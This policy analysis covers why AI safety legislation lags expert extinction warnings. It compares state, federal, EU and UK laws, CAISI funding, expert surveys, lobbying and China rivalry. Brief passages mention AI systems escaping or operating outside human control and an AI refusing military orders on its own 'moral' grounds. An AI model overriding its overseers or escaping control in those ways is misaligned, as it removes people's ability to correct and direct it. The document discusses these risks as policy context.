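Politicians have used the extinction warning mostly in speeches, letters and committee papers. Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak quoted the same sentence within six weeks of each other, but the AI Act does not include it and Britain has no comparable statute. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Sanders–Casar bills do include the threat to humanity in their main provisions, but Congress has not passed either bill.

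By 2026, legislators were relying less on experts' predictions and more on incidents. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls that summer's attacks "a warning shot to us all" and warns of damage to digital infrastructure. The disadvantage of arguing from incidents is that it focuses attention on harms of a similar scale.

The state laws replace extinction with a threshold of deaths or dollars in damage that a court can count. The AI Act sets no such threshold, and the two superintelligence bills instead use the test of whether a system could overpower humanity or the state.

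Enacted laws mostly require disclosure, while many proposals would require approval or impose a ban. Exceptions include the AI Act, which also requires developers to reduce risks, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let a company release a model that did badly in its tests. States have also begun to add outside checks. Illinois requires audits, and California Governor Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

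Comparing laws with proposals exaggerates how much the legislative process weakens bills, because a sponsor can propose anything without majority support. California and New York provide better evidence, because both legislatures passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the governor of each state stopped it. Legislators in both states were willing to go further than the laws eventually enacted.

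### Measuring the gap

The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged five risks most severe: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems), weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks, but do little about the other three. Of those three, competition matters most for extinction risk. The experts thought that practical countermeasures could lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by racing from about 17 to 7 percent over five years, one of the largest reductions in the study.

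The laws are closer to expert opinion on who should act. The experts gave the most responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. They gave much less to users and the public, whom they considered most exposed. Nearly all the duties in the table fall on developers.

The delay between warning and law is easier to measure. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 26 months after the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023, and enforcement began after 38. SB 53 took effect after 31 months, and the RAISE Act will do so after 43. After 42 months, neither the US federal government nor the UK has a binding frontier safety statute. These figures make the EU's response look slightly faster than it was, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the statement. If algorithms improved at the rate Epoch AI estimated, then by the time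 SB 53 took effect, developers needed about a fifteenth as much compute for the same performance as when the statement was published.

Public spending is a third measure. CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's own AI plan assigns to it. The president requested $27 million for 2027. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, CAISI would receive $850 million.

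CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* argues that small existential risks deserve attention, citing the $150 million a year NASA spends looking for large asteroids. That is ten times CAISI's budget. Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, or about 19,000 times CAISI's budget.

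CAISI's budget covers only part of the federal effort, since the NSA and the Energy Department also test models. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $55 million for AI research and measurement, including CAISI's regular $10 million, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Even $55 million is about a third of the asteroid budget.

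### Disagreement among experts

In May 2024, a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a road map for AI legislation after months of briefings. The road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. The documents described some participants in one briefing as "quite concerned" about severe harm and others as more optimistic. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, had told senators that she did not consider AI an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime.

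Probabilities would not have settled the argument, because a senator would have found no single expert view. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for most of the risks they assessed. Estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments, which the study cites for comparison, ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Part of the difference is due to how each study defined a catastrophe.

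Experts agree more about modest measures such as incident reporting, which even Narayanan and Kapoor support. Disagreement among experts can therefore explain why no government has banned superintelligence, but not why Congress has not required incident reporting.

### What legislators and officials believe

In January 2026, a contributor to the forum LessWrong used one language model to collect the public statements of every member of Congress on AI, and another to score them. *What Washington Says About AGI* concludes that only about 20 of the 535 members took artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at most tasks) seriously. The survey found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members. Members who said nothing may still take the technology seriously, and the author calls the scores noisy, but the results suggest that few members had publicly considered the technology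 behind the warnings.

Several of those 20 members, including Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Don Beyer, sponsored the strictest federal proposals. Beyer, one of the few legislators to argue from a probability, said that Congress could not ignore even a one in 1,000 chance of the end of humanity, because "one in a 1000 happens". Legislators who believe in the risk seem more likely to write such bills, but there are too few of them to pass one.

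Worry about AI is more common than belief that it will cause extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that members took turns describing their fears at a House roundtable in April 2026. One feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about pornographic images of real people, and a third worried that an AI system might, for "moral" reasons, stop American forces from killing. It would be hard to address all three concerns in a single law.

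National security officials appear more alarmed. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 111 practitioners answered more than 70 questions between April and July 2026. Of these practitioners, 87 percent had worked for the US government. Their median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they personally found acceptable, 61 percent put the risk at or above that level. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the survey adds that 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that killed 10 million people or more.

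The researchers recruited these practitioners through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, so the sample probably overrepresents worried people. The survey does show that the warning has reached parts of the government. In Britain, ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. Ministers still have not introduced a frontier AI bill, so ignorance cannot fully explain the lack of a law there.

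### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying firms in Washington received almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025, nearly nine times CAISI's budget. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that the fourth quarter's $37.2 million was a record. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

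Specialist AI companies spend less on lobbying than older technology companies but are catching up. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $3.6 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). These sums include lobbying on other subjects, such as digital taxes and online safety. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

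Companies also make up a growing share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Industry's share rose from 13 to 37 percent over that period, while academia's fell to 15 percent. Company witnesses sometimes warn about AI too, and Sam Altman recommended licensing to the Senate, but their larger share gives companies more influence over which remedies sound practical.

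Campaign spending came mainly from two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, which opposed Alex Bores, wants to block state AI rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Public First, whose donors include Dario Amodei, supports tighter regulation. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculates from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. They largely avoided close contests in the general election, which received only 5 percent of their direct spending. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

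Lobbying fits the state cases well. Companies and trade groups fought SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and the laws that followed were closer to what the industry would accept. Lobbying is a less convincing explanation for Congress's failure to pass anything. Industry money supported both sides, and the Senate almost unanimously rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. LaCasse reports that OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September 2026, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", but Congress still passed nothing. Companies may support legislation in general while resisting the provisions that would cost them most. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards that year, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and also circulated a draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

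### Competition with China

The LessWrong survey found that both parties discussed AI largely in terms of China, and that the most conservative members were more likely to discuss it only in those terms. House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump have both used the race with China as a reason to reject limits on AI development. The argument has force against a unilateral ban, as even some supporters of a treaty admit.

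Competition with China is a poor argument against disclosure, because a company does not fall behind a Chinese rival by reporting an escaped agent within 72 hours. China has more national AI rules than the United States and has kept catching up, according to *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a New York State Senate article defending state laws. This shows that regulation and rapid progress can coexist, but many of China's rules concern content, such as mandatory labels for AI-generated material, so it does not show that strict safety rules would not slow progress.

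The practitioners in Tkeshelashvili's survey, many of whom have worked on defence or intelligence, also leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed against safety. Just over half expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. These practitioners would probably say so if the rivalry made safety rules obviously unwise.

### Voters and nearer problems

Public opinion does not prevent governments from acting. In a 2023 poll described by the Benton Institute, 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development, 8 percent wanted to speed it up, and 70 percent agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which does not, found that 42 percent of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on the country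 over ten years, while 18 percent expect a positive one. Majorities across the political spectrum told the center that the government had done too little. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that British voters also want much stricter rules than their government does.

However, voters can easily agree with a pollster, and few choose a candidate because of superintelligence. The anger that made the super PACs more careful in 2026 was mostly about data centres and jobs. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that people resented AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

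Congress has passed an AI law on a problem with visible victims. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, targets intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. The same Republican Congress has enacted nothing on frontier models. This is partly because deepfakes already harm people, and partly because a law against them does not limit the industry's most profitable research. The first reason also explains why AI can be a major political issue while extinction remains a minor one.

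### Parties, vetoes and expertise

Regulating AI at first had broad support in both parties, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. The paper draws on case studies of state laws and a survey from late 2021 and early 2022, which 129 state legislators answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Cooperation between the parties became harder as lobbying grew more organised, debates turned to stricter rules, and AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed.

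In Washington, even a bill with support from both parties needs the votes of 60 senators and a president willing to sign it. "We move as slow as molasses," Senator Mitt Romney told Roll Call in 2024 about his own proposal. The dispute over state laws is another obstacle, although 57 percent of congressional aides surveyed favoured a mix of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may resist a Democratic plan for a House select committee on the subject.

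These obstacles explain much of the American delay but not the British one, because Labour has had a large majority in the House of Commons since 2024. Control by one party does not guarantee a strict law either. Democrats governed both California and New York when Newsom and Kathy Hochul rejected bans on dangerous releases.

A shortage of technical staff has also slowed governments. The Institute for Progress reports that the federal agency protecting critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after the company announced it. Officials who cannot examine a model will struggle to write standards for it. This helps explain why the EU took two years to start enforcing its rules and why the SAFE AI Act allows 18 months. But California wrote SB 53 without a specialised AI regulator, and drafting disclosure rules takes few experts.

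The shortage is also partly a choice. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed in January 2026 that CAISI could use more money, according to FedScoop (2026). The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have authorised $100 million a year, as Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) notes, but Congress did not pass it.

### Is the gap proper caution?

Some critics think legislators have given the warnings too much weight. In 2024, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* argued that well-funded campaigners had swayed lawmakers with a one-sided story that most experts did not share. On this view, Schumer's road map rightly included little about extinction, and we should expect a gap between researchers' fears and the law when the evidence is weak. This is one side of the evidence dilemma described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

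Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, argued the opposite in a 2024 report. He wrote that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late", because AI develops faster than governments make policy.

Caution explains well why SB 53 collects information without preventing releases, and why Sunak created a testing institute before writing a law. It explains the federal government's record less well, because weak evidence is a good reason not to ban a technology but doesn't justify failing to collect more evidence. A government waiting for better evidence would pay for tests, require incident reports and publish what it learned. Congress gave CAISI $10 million and has required no reports. In September 2026, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right had to ask the administration for the details of its voluntary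 testing system, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.
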